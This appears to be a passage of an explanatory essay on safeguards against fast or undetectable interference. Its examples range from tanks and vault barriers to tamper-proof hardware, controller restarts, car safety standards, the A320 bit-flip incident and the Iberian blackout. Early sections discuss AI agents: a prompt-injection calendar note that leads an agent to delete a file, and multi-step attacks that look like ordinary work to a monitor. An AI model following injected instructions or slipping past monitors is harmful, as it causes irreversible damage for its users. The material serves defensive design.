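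Accidents can alter weights too. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) points out that memory faults can silently corrupt a model in use, and reports that a moderately sized model repaired a damaged copy of its own weights. A damaged model would have to rely on its damaged weights to repair itself.

### Irreversible actions in a single step

For an AI agent, a payment that nobody can reverse might be the equivalent of 60 litres tipped into the tank at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study this problem for financial firms whose agents rely on the same underlying model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper's views are their own.

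They prove that when the harmful event is irreversible, the chance that it eventually happens is the same for every *runtime policy*, meaning every way of monitoring the agents and intervening while they run. The chance depends only on the *hazard rate*, which is how often such events arise. In the simplest case, with a constant hazard rate λ, the probability of at least one event by time *t* is

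1 − e^(−λt).

This formula has no term for the monitor. Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one in a million is a ruinous payment. The probability of at least one such payment within a year is about 97 per cent, however quickly the monitor notices it. If the firm made these payments ten times rarer, for example by preventing most agents from making large payments, the probability would drop to 31 per cent.

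The proof assumes what Nagaraj and Lee call *commit-exogeneity*, which in effect means that nothing the monitor does while the agents run can change how often they commit irreversible actions. A related assumption earlier in the paper is that review cannot intercept such an action. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, so whether it applies to a particular system depends on whether they hold there. They hold if the monitor reads a log of payments that have already gone out, but not if the bank delays every large payment for an hour and the monitor can cancel it during that time.

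The result therefore concerns which measures can work, and doesn't show how likely a disaster is. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numerical parameters as illustrative and leave estimating them from real systems as an open problem.

One objection is that most harmful actions take several steps. To steal a firm's customer list, an agent might have to open a hostile email, search the files, collect the records and send them out. Only the last step is irreversible, so a monitor could intervene at any of the first three. If it has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each one, it misses all three one time in eight.

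The objection is sound when the earlier steps look suspicious. *When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a survey by Yang, Xu and colleagues of attacks on groups of cooperating agents, describes many that pass through several stages, such as a message, a shared memory and a borrowed permission. A monitor can intervene at a stage only if it can observe that stage and control what happens next. The survey also describes attacks in which every exchange is valid by itself and the harm comes from the combination. If the earlier steps look exactly like ordinary work, the monitor flags them no more often than it flags ordinary work, so extra steps provide no extra warning.

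Prompt injection can also reduce the number of extra steps needed to cause harm. In the calendar attack, the user had asked the agent to reschedule a meeting, so opening the calendar and reading the note were already part of the task. The attacker needed the agent to take only one more step, deleting a file. The deletion was irreversible unless someone had kept a backup.

Attackers may also need several attempts before one works. David C therefore advises firms to log failed actions, which may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. These logs give less warning when many firms' agents use the same model, because an attacker can practise on a private account and send the victim only the version that works.

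## Protection that does not depend on reacting

If the tank's controller is too slow, or an intruder can falsify its gauge, the owner can fit an overflow pipe near the top of the tank that drains into a ditch. Water that reaches the pipe runs out. The pipe has no sensor, controller or moving parts, so it works even when the water rises too fast for the controller or the gauge doesn't show the rise.

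An intruder with enough water can still cause a flood despite the pipe. Suppose the tank is a metre deep, each centimetre of depth holds a litre, and the pipe's hole is 12 centimetres wide with its centre 10 centimetres below the rim. By the standard formula for flow through an opening, the pipe carries about 9.5 litres a second when the water is at the rim. An inflow of 6 litres a second is too much for the drain however fast it opens, but with the pipe the water never reaches the rim. Tipping in 60 litres at once still causes a flood.

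The bottom of the hole is 16 centimetres below the rim, so the tank now stores at most 84 litres. The ditch has to take whatever comes out. Leaves or a rag pushed in by an intruder can block the pipe, so somebody has to inspect it, but they can do that on a quiet morning with no deadline.

### Shields, missing powers and spare room

The overflow pipe is a *standing countermeasure*, which is in effect whether or not anything is wrong. Shields and isolation work in the same way. A plate with a small hole in the supply pipe can limit the inflow to 4 litres a second, which the drain can handle. A locked lid keeps out hoses and buckets, and a controller with no internet connection can't be reached over the internet. These measures work against both fast and undetectable interference, up to the strength they were built to withstand.

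Isolation also inconveniences the owner. The tank takes longer to fill through the narrowed pipe, and staff have to drive to the pump house to change a setting. They may also bring in interference themselves, for example on a memory stick with a software update.

Another approach is to remove a dangerous capability. Suppose the owner also worries about the tank running dry. If the drain's outlet is at the tank's 20-litre mark, neither a false alarm nor a hijacked controller can make it empty the tank below that level. The owner gives up the use of those 20 litres. Taking away an AI agent's power to make large payments works the same way.

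Extra headroom gives the controller more time to act. At an inflow of 4 litres a second, every 4 litres of free space adds one second. If nobody detects the interference, as with a very slow leak, the extra headroom only delays the harm.

If the total amount of interference is limited, a system with enough headroom doesn't need to respond. Even with its drain shut, a tank with 140 litres of free space can hold everything in the intruder's tanker lorry. The drawback is that the tank has to be large and stay mostly empty.

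### Delay has to come after detection

Barriers such as doors and locks can slow an intruder until guards arrive, but only if the alarm comes early enough. The rule in physical security is that the delay remaining after detection must be longer than the response time. A safe that takes an hour to crack gives guards no time to respond if nobody detects the burglar until the safe is open.

Bennett (1977) turned this rule into a calculation that could run on a programmable pocket calculator. The method, developed at Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is called *EASI*, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. *EASI Model*, an appendix to a textbook on physical protection, defines the calculation's result as the probability that the guards receive an alarm while they still have time to respond.

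Sandia National Laboratories (2005) counts detection as complete only when the sensor works, the signal reaches the alarm station and the guards assess it. If each step independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance of detection is only 73 per cent.

Suppose the tank is in a pump house and an intruder has to pass four barriers to turn on the water. The sensor on each barrier can detect the intruder only at the moment the intruder starts work on that barrier. The guards take 300 seconds to arrive.

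| Barrier | Chance of detection | Delay | Delay remaining at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 30% | 30 s | 480 s |
| Outer door | 60% | 90 s | 450 s |
| Inner door | 80% | 240 s | 360 s |
| Lock on the water valve | 90% | 120 s | 120 s |

An alarm at the inner door leaves the guards 360 seconds, which is enough time to respond, but an alarm at the valve leaves only 120, which is too little. The *critical detection point* is the last point on the path at which the remaining delay still exceeds the response time. Here it is the start of the inner door. The probability that the intruder gets past every sensor up to that point is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 5.6 per cent, so the guards arrive in time in 94.4 per cent of cases. The valve's sensor is the best of the four, but it doesn't raise this figure because its alarm comes too late.

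If the guards took 400 seconds, the critical detection point would move back to the outer door, and their chance of success would fall to 72 per cent.

These figures treat all the times as fixed. EASI allows them to vary, and combines the chances as

P = Σ (1 − p₁)…(1 − pᵢ₋₁) · pᵢ · rᵢ,

where pᵢ is the chance of detection at barrier *i* and rᵢ the chance that guards who receive an alarm there arrive in time. The terms before pᵢ give the chance that the intruder has passed all the earlier barriers undetected. Suppose each delay and the guards' response time have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the average. The values of rᵢ are then 93, 89, 69 and 3 per cent, and the overall chance of stopping the intruder is 81 per cent. Most of the loss comes from alarms at the inner door, which leave an average margin of only 60 seconds.

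The order of the barriers matters as much as their strength. If the owner strengthens the fence so that it takes 240 seconds to get through and weakens the inner door so that it takes 30, the total delay stays at 480 seconds. But an alarm at the outer door now leaves the guards only 240 seconds to arrive. If the times don't vary, only the fence's sensor can bring the guards in time, and the chance of stopping the intruder drops from 94 to 30 per cent. An owner with a limited budget should therefore put the sensors as far out as possible and the strongest barriers close to what they protect.

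An intruder who knows the layout will move quietly up to the critical detection point and quickly after it. With a tool that opens the original inner door in 20 seconds, the whole path takes 260 seconds, so even an alarm at the fence comes too late. The intruder may also take another path, such as the roof. EASI evaluates one path at a time, so *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* stresses the need to identify the most critical scenarios for each target.

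The delay figures are also uncertain. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology* (2013), analysts traditionally add up the times for separate tasks, with little regard for stress or lost efficiency over a long series of tasks. They then assume a highly skilled intruder, which can make the times unrealistically short and lead to expensive barriers.

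Barriers cost money and slow down honest staff. They also help only if someone detects the intruder. If every pᵢ is zero, the result is zero no matter how strong the barriers are.

### Hardware that erases its keys

Some devices have to protect themselves because no guard could reach them in time. A module that holds a bank's cryptographic keys, for example, may end up in a thief's workshop. Its designers can make it erase the keys as soon as it detects an intrusion. This is still a reaction, but it relies only on parts inside the module, and cutting power to the memory takes very little time.

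*Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000) describes a design that surrounds the circuit board with a screen of fine conducting lines. Hard resin covers the screen, and a metal case encloses everything. Drilling through the resin is likely to break a line or join two, which changes the screen's electrical resistance. A circuit then disconnects the memory that stores the keys and shorts its power pin to ground, which erases its contents.

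Weingart describes an attack that could be too fast even for this. A shaped explosive charge can penetrate the package at up to 25,000 feet (about 7.6 kilometres) a second. At that speed it crosses a centimetre in little more than a millionth of a second, and it can destroy the erasing circuit before the power is cut. The attacker may then have between a few seconds and a minute to reconnect the memory before its contents fade.

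Other attacks use conditions that the screen can't sense. Below freezing, the type of memory Weingart discusses can keep its contents for seconds to hours without power, so an attacker can chill the module before breaking in. X-rays can burn in the contents so that neither cutting the power nor overwriting removes them. Designers can add sensors for cold and radiation, but an affordable radiation sensor measured only the intensity at each moment, not the total dose. A source too weak to trigger the alarm could therefore burn in keys that stayed unchanged for long enough.

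Weingart recommends regularly scrambling or inverting the stored data so that no pattern stays in place long enough to slowly burn in. This is another standing countermeasure, and it works without measuring the radiation.

In FIPS 140-1, the older American standard for such hardware, *environmental failure protection* meant that a device had to detect conditions outside its safe operating range and respond. Weingart explains that an ordinary loss of power should only stop the device, but a dangerous temperature should make it erase its critical data.

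The second-highest level of the current standard, FIPS 140-3, lets manufacturers either build in this protection or use *environmental failure testing*, in which a laboratory checks that extreme conditions don't compromise the device's security. The highest level requires the built-in protection. Both options cover only temperature and voltage, not X-rays.

Erasing the keys prevents their disclosure, but the owner loses them too. A module may erase its keys needlessly if it gets too cold in a delivery van, so Weingart advises designers to consider the temperatures it will be exposed to in transport. The protection may also fail if honest users leave an attacker alone with the module. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance* (1996) describes how a service engineer could disable the protection on a bank's security module on one visit and extract the keys on the next. Banks dealt with this by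 watching the room and controlling service visits.

### Restarts on a schedule

A controller can remove an intruder without detecting it by restarting at set times and loading a clean copy of its program from memory that nobody can alter. An intruder may have full control between restarts, so the machine has to survive until the next one. Many machines can, because they have *inertia*. A warehouse takes time to heat up even with every heater on, and a heavy vehicle takes time to change direction.

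In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) worked out how long a controller can safely run between restarts. After each restart, the controller keeps its network connections closed while a simple safety program runs the machine and another program calculates the next restart time. The controller then sends that time to a separate timer chip and opens its connections. The chip accepts only one setting per restart, so even an intruder who takes over the whole controller can't change the timer.

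The chosen time has to meet three conditions:

1. Nothing an intruder could do before the next restart is complete would take the machine out of its safe set.
2. Whatever state the intruder leaves the machine in, the safety program can keep it in the safe set for a further fixed period.
3. By the end of that period, the safety program will have brought the machine to a state from which it can keep it safe indefinitely.

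If no restart time meets these conditions, the connections stay closed while the safety program moves the machine further from danger.

Suppose the tank's intruder has a hose that delivers 4 litres a second and can hijack the controller to keep the drain shut. The tank fills in 12.5 seconds, so if a restart takes 0.4 seconds, the controller can stay connected for at most about 12 seconds. After the restart, the open drain lowers the level by only a litre a second, so it takes about 50 seconds to return the tank to 50 litres. If the intruder attacked after every restart, the controller would be isolated or restarting about four-fifths of the time. The tank would not overflow, but staff would rarely be able to reach the controller from outside.

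Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a small laboratory helicopter mounted on a stand and on a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20 and 30 degrees:

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Time to restart | 0.39 s (measured) | 10 s (assumed) |
| Share of time the main controller is available | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The availability figures are averages over the states in which each system can operate, weighted toward the common ones. In the harshest test, a simulated intruder turned off the helicopter's fans as soon as the connections opened after each restart. The helicopter never hit the surface below, but it made no progress along its course. In the warehouse test, the intruder turned on both heaters when it was 45 degrees outside, and the system restarted before the room reached 30 degrees.

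Other machines can restart even more often. *YOLO* (Arroyo, Ibn Ziad and colleagues, 2019) found that a car's engine controller could reset every 125 milliseconds, and a quadcopter's flight controller every second, without becoming unsafe. After a reset, these controllers get most of the information they need by reading their sensors again. But a quadcopter can calibrate its sensors only on the ground, so the calibration data must stay in memory through resets in flight, where an intruder could try to alter them.

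Restarting doesn't repair the weakness that let the intruder in. Arroyo and colleagues therefore change the program's layout at each reset, so that an attack that worked before may fail the next time. They cite an attack on an ordinary computer that took at least 29 seconds to work out the layout by trial and error. They estimate that it would take more than four minutes on a slower controller chip, which would reset long before the attack finished. An attack that works at once, such as one that exploits a faulty check on a number, would still succeed.

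When the restart times don't meet Abdi and colleagues' conditions, restarting may or may not help. The chance that an intruder causes damage within *k* periods of length δ is

1 − (1 − P(δ))ᵏ,

where P(δ) is the chance of damage in the first period after a restart. Restarts help if attacks take time to build up, because each restart throws away the intruder's progress. If damage is equally likely in every second, they make no difference. If attacks mostly succeed soon after the controller starts, frequent restarts give the intruder more of these opportunities. Abdi and colleagues show an example in which restarting makes damage more likely for part of the time.

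Scheduled restarts are useful against undetectable software intrusions, as long as the machine has enough inertia. They don't help against false sensor readings, which would mislead the clean program too. They also can't undo the theft of information, though they give the intruder less time to collect it.

### Recovery within a fixed time

If the system can detect a faulty computer, it can replace that computer alone and leave the rest running. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2015) named this *bounded-time recovery* in *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule*. With this approach, a system may give wrong commands for up to *R* seconds after a new fault appears, but must then return to correct operation.

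They place this between two older approaches. If *R* is zero, the system has to hide every fault completely. If *R* has no limit, the system only has to recover eventually, as a self-stabilising system does.

The limit *R* has to be shorter than the time *D* for which the machine can survive wrong commands. If an intruder controls *f* computers, they can misbehave one after another, each starting when the system has just recovered from the last. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest

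R = D/f.

When the hose runs at 4 litres a second, the tank can survive a closed drain for 12.5 seconds. So if an intruder might control three of the system's computers, the system should recover from each within about 4 seconds.

In the design Chen and colleagues propose, engineers work out in advance which computers will take over which tasks after each combination of failures. While the system runs, several computers carry out the same important task and compare results. When they find a fault, they send evidence to the other computers, which check it and switch to the prepared plan. If too few healthy computers remain, the system drops less important tasks, so an aircraft might stop showing films to keep its flight controls working.

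This approach needs fewer computers than hiding the fault. *BTR for CPS*, the web page of a University of Pennsylvania project, lists *f* + 1 copies of each task, compared with 3*f* + 1 for a standard method that hides the effects of *f* faulty computers. At least one of the *f* + 1 copies is sound, so a wrong result will conflict with a correct one. Inertia then gives the system the time it needs to find out which is wrong.

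The 2015 paper was a proposal and reported no measured recovery times. *REBOUND* (2021) presents a method that lets a system take useful action even when an intruder controls most of its computers. In the project's simulation of a Volvo car's network, an attack disturbed the cruise control for tens of milliseconds before the system recovered. A car's speed hardly changes in that time, so the recovery is fast enough for cruise control. But if an attacker takes over the power steering on a motorway, the system has only a few milliseconds to recover, according to Penn Engineering's *Linh Thi Xuan Phan Builds New Defenses for Cyber Physical Infrastructure*.

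Finding the faulty computer can also be hard. If one computer reports that an expected message never arrived, the sender may have failed to send it, or the report may be false. Chen and colleagues suggest that the system stop using the link between the two computers, record such reports, and treat a computer that appears in many of them as faulty.

*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to groups of robots, where a hijacked robot can crash into things as well as send false messages. Each robot has to pass regular checks by several others, which replay its recorded sensor readings and commands to see whether it followed its program. Two trusted chips, costing about 3 euros each, certify the records and control access to the motors and radio. A robot that doesn't collect enough recent approvals goes into a safe mode, which may cut the power to its motors.

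The chip that controls the motors stops the robot unless others keep confirming that all is well, so it doesn't have to detect an attack. A hijacked robot can't escape this by ignoring the checks or driving out of radio range. The drawback is that a healthy robot also has to stop if it loses contact for too long.

In a simulation with 25 robots, one hijacked robot kept the rest away from their destination by sending false positions. With the checks in place, the system soon disabled the hijacked robot, and the others arrived. But Gandhi and colleagues concede that lasting damage could occur before the shutdown. Some warehouse robots move at 8 metres a second, so they could travel 32 metres in the 4 seconds between the simulation's checks. Gandhi and colleagues suggest keeping the robots further apart, which is another use of headroom.

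### Copies out of reach

Restarting from a clean program and erasing the keys in a stolen module both require a good copy somewhere else. A copy can make up for a loss that was too fast to prevent, such as an agent deleting a database in one step, even if the owner doesn't notice right away. Braham's water reserve served the same purpose.

The copy has to be out of reach of whatever damages the original. A second disk in the same computer protects against disk failure but not against an intruder who can write to both disks. A disk in a locked cupboard is safer, but it is exposed whenever someone connects it to update it. Some storage services accept new copies but don't allow old ones to be changed or deleted until a set date, which avoids this problem if the intruder can't change the service's rules.

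Interference can go unnoticed for longer than the copies are kept. Suppose the owner makes a copy every night and keeps each for 30 days. If an intruder starts altering the records and nobody notices for 40 days, every remaining copy contains alterations. Keeping one copy a month for several years would help, but it would take more storage and the restored data would be older.

Restoring a daily copy takes time and can lose up to a day's work. Copies also increase the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one of them. Some kinds of harm can't be reversed by restoring a copy. For example, a copy of the controller's program can get the tank working again, but it can't undo the water damage in the room below.

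### Orbital debris

A spacecraft in low orbit needs nearly all of these measures, and there is still a range of threats that it can neither avoid nor withstand. The threats are fragments of old satellites and rockets, which typically strike at about 10 kilometres a second. The European Space Agency (ESA) estimated how many objects were in orbit around the Earth in August 2024:

| Size | Estimated number | Main protection for a crewed station |
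|---|---|---|
| Over 10 cm | 54,000 | Tracking and avoidance |
| 1 to 10 cm | 1.2 million | Usually none |
| 1 mm to 1 cm | 140 million | Shielding |

Ground stations track the larger pieces and predict their paths. In 2025, ESA reported about 40,000 tracked objects. NASA's rules call for moving the International Space Station if the chance of a collision is above 1 in 10,000, unless the move would put the crew at greater risk. Planning the move takes hours, but the forecast usually comes early enough.

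The station's shields against small debris have a thin outer sheet some distance in front of the hull. A fragment that hits the sheet breaks into a cloud of much smaller particles. The cloud spreads out before it reaches the hull, which can withstand many weak impacts better than one strong one. According to NASA, the station's critical parts can normally survive debris up to about a centimetre across.

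Most pieces between these sizes are too small to track reliably and too large for the shields to stop. A solid aluminium ball 1 centimetre across, moving at 10 kilometres a second, has about as much energy as a one-tonne car at 43 kilometres an hour. A ball 5 centimetres across has 125 times as much, roughly the energy of 2 kilograms of TNT. Shields strong enough to stop it would be far too heavy to put on the whole station.

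Ground stations can't warn the crew about these pieces, and a sensor on board wouldn't solve the problem. If it detected the 5-centimetre ball from 100 kilometres away, the crew would have ten seconds, and a station weighing more than 400 tonnes can't move out of the way in that time.

The only remaining protection is to make a hit less likely or less harmful. Designers can put the strongest shields on the side facing forward, where most debris hits, and divide the station into modules with hatches between them. The crew also keep a spacecraft docked so that they can leave.

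In November 2025, three Chinese astronauts were about to return from the Tiangong station when the crew found small cracks in a window of Shenzhou-20, the capsule that was meant to provide this escape. China's space agency judged that debris had probably caused the cracks, and its engineers estimated that the fragment was less than a millimetre across. Shields on a station's hull can easily stop a fragment that small, but a window can't have a metal sheet in front of it.

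The three astronauts went home on 14 November in Shenzhou-21, the capsule that had brought their replacements. The spare had worked, but the three new crew members then had no safe way to return for eleven days, until an empty capsule, Shenzhou-22, arrived on 25 November.

Operators can also limit the number of new fragments. Many existing fragments came from abandoned rocket stages whose leftover fuel exploded, sometimes years after launch. Operators now commonly vent the tanks and discharge the batteries when a mission ends, so that the stage can't explode once nobody controls it. This uses a little fuel and planning time, and it doesn't remove the 1.2 million pieces already in the dangerous range.

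## How designers can set and state the limits of protection

For each kind of interference, a designer has to decide whether to deal with it using an automatic response, a pipe, a barrier, a restart or a backup copy. The designer also has to tell the owner which kinds the system isn't protected against, or the owner may install it somewhere it can't survive.

### A procedure for sorting interference

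1. Name the harm and write down the safe set in numbers.
2. List the kinds of interference that the environment allows, with the greatest strength of each.
3. Work out the deadline for each kind, starting from the worst state the system is normally in.
4. Measure the worst-case reaction time.
5. Check what each sensor can miss.
6. Mark each kind as defended by reaction, defended passively or not defended.

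In step 4, engineers deliberately cause the interference under the worst conditions, such as when the processor is busiest and the battery is nearly flat, because an average reaction time isn't enough.

In step 6, designers count reaction as a defense against a kind of interference only if the sensors detect it and the response is strong enough and early enough. If a passive measure would also work, it is often the better choice. Ali and Fransen advise against autonomous protection in fixed, predictable conditions, where it adds complexity without much benefit.

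Some kinds of interference should always end up listed as "not defended", since no system that can be harmed is protected against everything. If none are listed that way, the designer probably stopped listing too early.

### A motor controller in a car

Suppose an electric car weighs 1,500 kilograms and its motor can push it forward with 6,000 newtons of force, accelerating it at 4 metres per second squared. The motor controller reads the accelerator pedal and sets the motor's current. A second processor, the monitor, checks that the motor's turning force, or *torque*, matches what the driver asked for.

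The main harm is that the car lurches forward and hits somebody. The designer considers a car standing on level ground with a pedestrian one metre in front of it. The safe set requires the car to stop within that metre if the driver's foot is off the accelerator. The electronics must also stay cool enough not to burn out.

Suppose a cosmic ray flips a bit in the controller's memory and the motor delivers full torque for *T* seconds. The car travels 2*T*² metres during the surge. If the driver brakes one second after the surge ends, the car rolls another 4*T* metres before braking and about 1.3*T*² metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The total reaches one metre when *T* is about 0.21 seconds, so that is the controller's deadline.

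The monitor checks the torque every 10 milliseconds and acts only after five disagreements in a row, to keep false alarms rare. In the worst case, this takes 50 milliseconds. Filtering the sensor signals adds 15 milliseconds, sending the shutdown signal adds 5, and the torque takes another 10 to die away. The total reaction time is therefore 80 milliseconds, well within the deadline.

The monitor has to ignore differences below 5 per cent of full torque because its sensors aren't accurate enough. An unwanted torque of that size moves the car slowly, and a driver who brakes within about 3.1 seconds still stops in time. If the car is parked with nobody in it, the parking brake has to hold it.

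A loose floor mat that holds the accelerator down is a harder case. The pedal sensors correctly report a pressed pedal, but their reading is the same whether a mat or a foot is pressing it, so the controller can't detect the mat. The driver would have to brake within 0.55 seconds, which is too fast for most people. The designer can have the system cut the motor's power whenever somebody presses the brake, which is safe in either case. This helps at higher speeds with more open road ahead, but protecting the pedestrian requires a clip that keeps the mat in place.

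| Interference | Deadline | Worst-case reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip causes full torque | 210 ms | 80 ms | Defended by reaction |
| Unwanted torque below 5% | 3.1 s | About 2 s (driver) | Defended by reaction if a driver is present |
| Blocked cooling pump | 120 s | 5 s | Defended by reaction |
| Voltage spike turns on two transistors that short-circuit the battery | 10 µs | Over 10 ms | Defended passively, by a circuit that blocks one while the other is on |
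| Floor mat holds the accelerator down | 0.55 s | 1 s (driver) | Defended passively, by a clip |
| Intruder reprograms both processors | 210 ms | No response | Not defended |

The designer also has to look for errors that affect several sensors at once. The monitor calculates the torque from three current sensors, whose correct readings always add up to zero. If one sensor drifts, the sum is no longer zero, which reveals the error. But if heat changes the reference voltage that all three share, so that each reads 20 per cent low, the sum is still zero and the controller supplies 25 per cent more current than it should. This is harmless when the driver is not pressing the accelerator, because the intended current is zero. On a long climb, the extra current heats the motor's windings about 56 per cent more, which a temperature sensor can detect.

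### Time limits in safety standards

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical systems in road vehicles, has its own terms for these quantities. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The *fault detection time interval* runs from the fault to its detection, and the *fault reaction time interval* runs from detection until the system reaches a safe state. Detection and reaction together must fit within the fault-tolerant interval. In the car example, detection takes 65 milliseconds and reaction takes 15, so the total of 80 milliseconds fits within the fault-tolerant interval of 210.

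The engineer must define the hazardous event as the moment when the driver can no longer stop in time. At full torque, the car would reach the pedestrian after 0.7 seconds, but a controller that cut the torque just before then would act far too late, because the car would already be moving at nearly 10 kilometres an hour.

Engineers in factories and chemical plants use a similar term, *process safety time*. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines it as the time from the failure to the deadline for completing the protective action. IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, defines it as the time from the failure to the hazardous event. For the tank with an inflow of 4 litres a second, both definitions give 12.5 seconds. They give different times for a chemical reactor that keeps heating after its valve closes, and a designer who confuses them may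 close the valve too late.

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of a component's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. ISO 26262 treats 60 per cent as low coverage, 90 as medium and 99 as high. Suppose a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, and a fault that could cause a lurch occurs once in ten million hours of driving. The fleet would have 40 such faults a year. With 90 per cent coverage, the mechanisms would fail to detect or control 4 of them a year, and with 99 per cent, one every two or three years.

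These percentages, weighted by how often each type of failure occurs, cover only random hardware failures, not programming mistakes or intruders, who choose their attacks. Car makers use separate standards for attacks (ISO/SAE 21434) and for systems that work as designed but can't cope with the situation (ISO 21448).

### Writing down the assumptions

The calculations for the car hold only in certain conditions. An automated driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it is designed to work in. For a driverless taxi, this might be dry city streets with a speed limit below 50 kilometres an hour. The taxi needs to detect that it is leaving this domain and stop safely in time, but fog can arrive before it finds somewhere to park.

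A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and links each to tests or calculations. Many engineers draw it as a diagram in which assumptions have their own symbol, so readers can find and challenge them.

In the safety case for the motor controller, the designers might claim that "with nobody pressing the accelerator, no single random fault moves the car more than a metre". Their assumptions would include the car's weight, the motor's maximum force, level ground, and a driver who brakes within a second. They should also list what the claim does not cover, such as an intruder who reprograms both processors.

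Stating the assumptions as numbers lets engineers check whether a later change breaks the guarantee. If the manufacturer puts the same controller in a sports model with twice the force, the deadline drops to about 110 milliseconds. The controller still meets it, but its margin shrinks from 130 milliseconds to 30. If an engineer then added four more checks to reduce false alarms, the controller would miss the deadline.

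A similar format could work for software agents. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* proposes a "contract" for each defence that states which attack path the defence covers, what it can observe, where it can intervene, what it trusts and how the system recovers. An owner can check such a contract against the planned use, which isn't possible with a general promise that an agent is secure.

### The A320 and the flipped bit

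On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

Two Elevator Aileron Computers (ELACs) help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, which records a pitch fault in ELAC 2 and notes that the autopilot stayed on. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators (BEA), the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The notice says the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between the ELACs.

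The system therefore registered a fault and recovered. Whether it recovered in time depends on the safe set, because the correction came soon enough to save the aircraft but too late to prevent injuries to 22 people. A larger movement of the elevator might have left much less time. In the worst case, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the aircraft could exceed the loads its structure can bear.

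On 28 November 2025, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) told airlines to replace software version L104 before the next flight. According to the alert, L104 was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran on one type of ELAC. The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft.

The Sun probably did not cause the JetBlue incident. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) reports that University of Surrey researchers found only normal radiation for the aircraft's altitude. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space weather centre SIDC, gives a cosmic ray from outside the solar system as the more likely cause. Such particles arrive all the time, so the radiation environment may have been ordinary.

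If so, the failed assumption was that the flight computers could tolerate an ordinary bit flip. Airbus found that earlier software on the same hardware was not vulnerable. In its alert, Airbus also describes L104 as supporting a package called "Safety Beyond Standard", so an upgrade meant to improve safety seems to have weakened an existing protection.

Engineers have known how to handle bit flips for decades. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the software for the Airbus A380's landing gear, which kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another. Daniels suspects that L104 added functions that lacked this kind of protection and that the other channels didn't cross-check, but calls this a guess.

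The cause is also less certain than the recall suggests. According to SIDC, Airbus tested many scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft parts and ruled out all but a bit flip. This method can identify the true cause only if it is among the scenarios tested. In July 2026, EASA still described the ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor", and the American investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May.

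A solar storm arrived on 11 November 2025, while the affected software was still in service. SIDC reports that radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level, enough to cause about 60 errors an hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte would have an error about every 17 hours. A fleet of thousands of aircraft with such computers would have many errors every hour, so designers can't treat a bit flip as a rare event.

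### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the blackout affected nearly 60 million people and that restoring the last supplies took about 17 hours. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that excessively high voltage caused the blackout, which was the first of this kind in Europe.

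Grid operators control voltage largely with *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, as can coils called *shunt reactors*.

When the voltage gets too high, a generator's protective equipment disconnects it to prevent damage. A generator that was absorbing reactive power then stops doing so, and the voltage rises further. This may disconnect the next generator. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and the trade publication Digital Substation give the sequence:

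| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

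The operators had voltage readings, and large variations had begun at 10:30. But according to pv magazine, they had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. The first disconnection also happened while the grid's voltage was still within its limit. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports 417.9 kilovolts on the grid side of the transformer that tripped, below Spain's upper limit of 435. The panel later found that many generators' protection settings broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs.

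The peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid 22 seconds after that first disconnection. Staff switched the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff couldn't connect the rest in time.

The operators had also used up some of their headroom earlier that day while dealing with another problem. Power had been swinging back and forth across the grid, and they followed a standard procedure that calmed the swings but raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some reactors because the voltage dropped during the swings.

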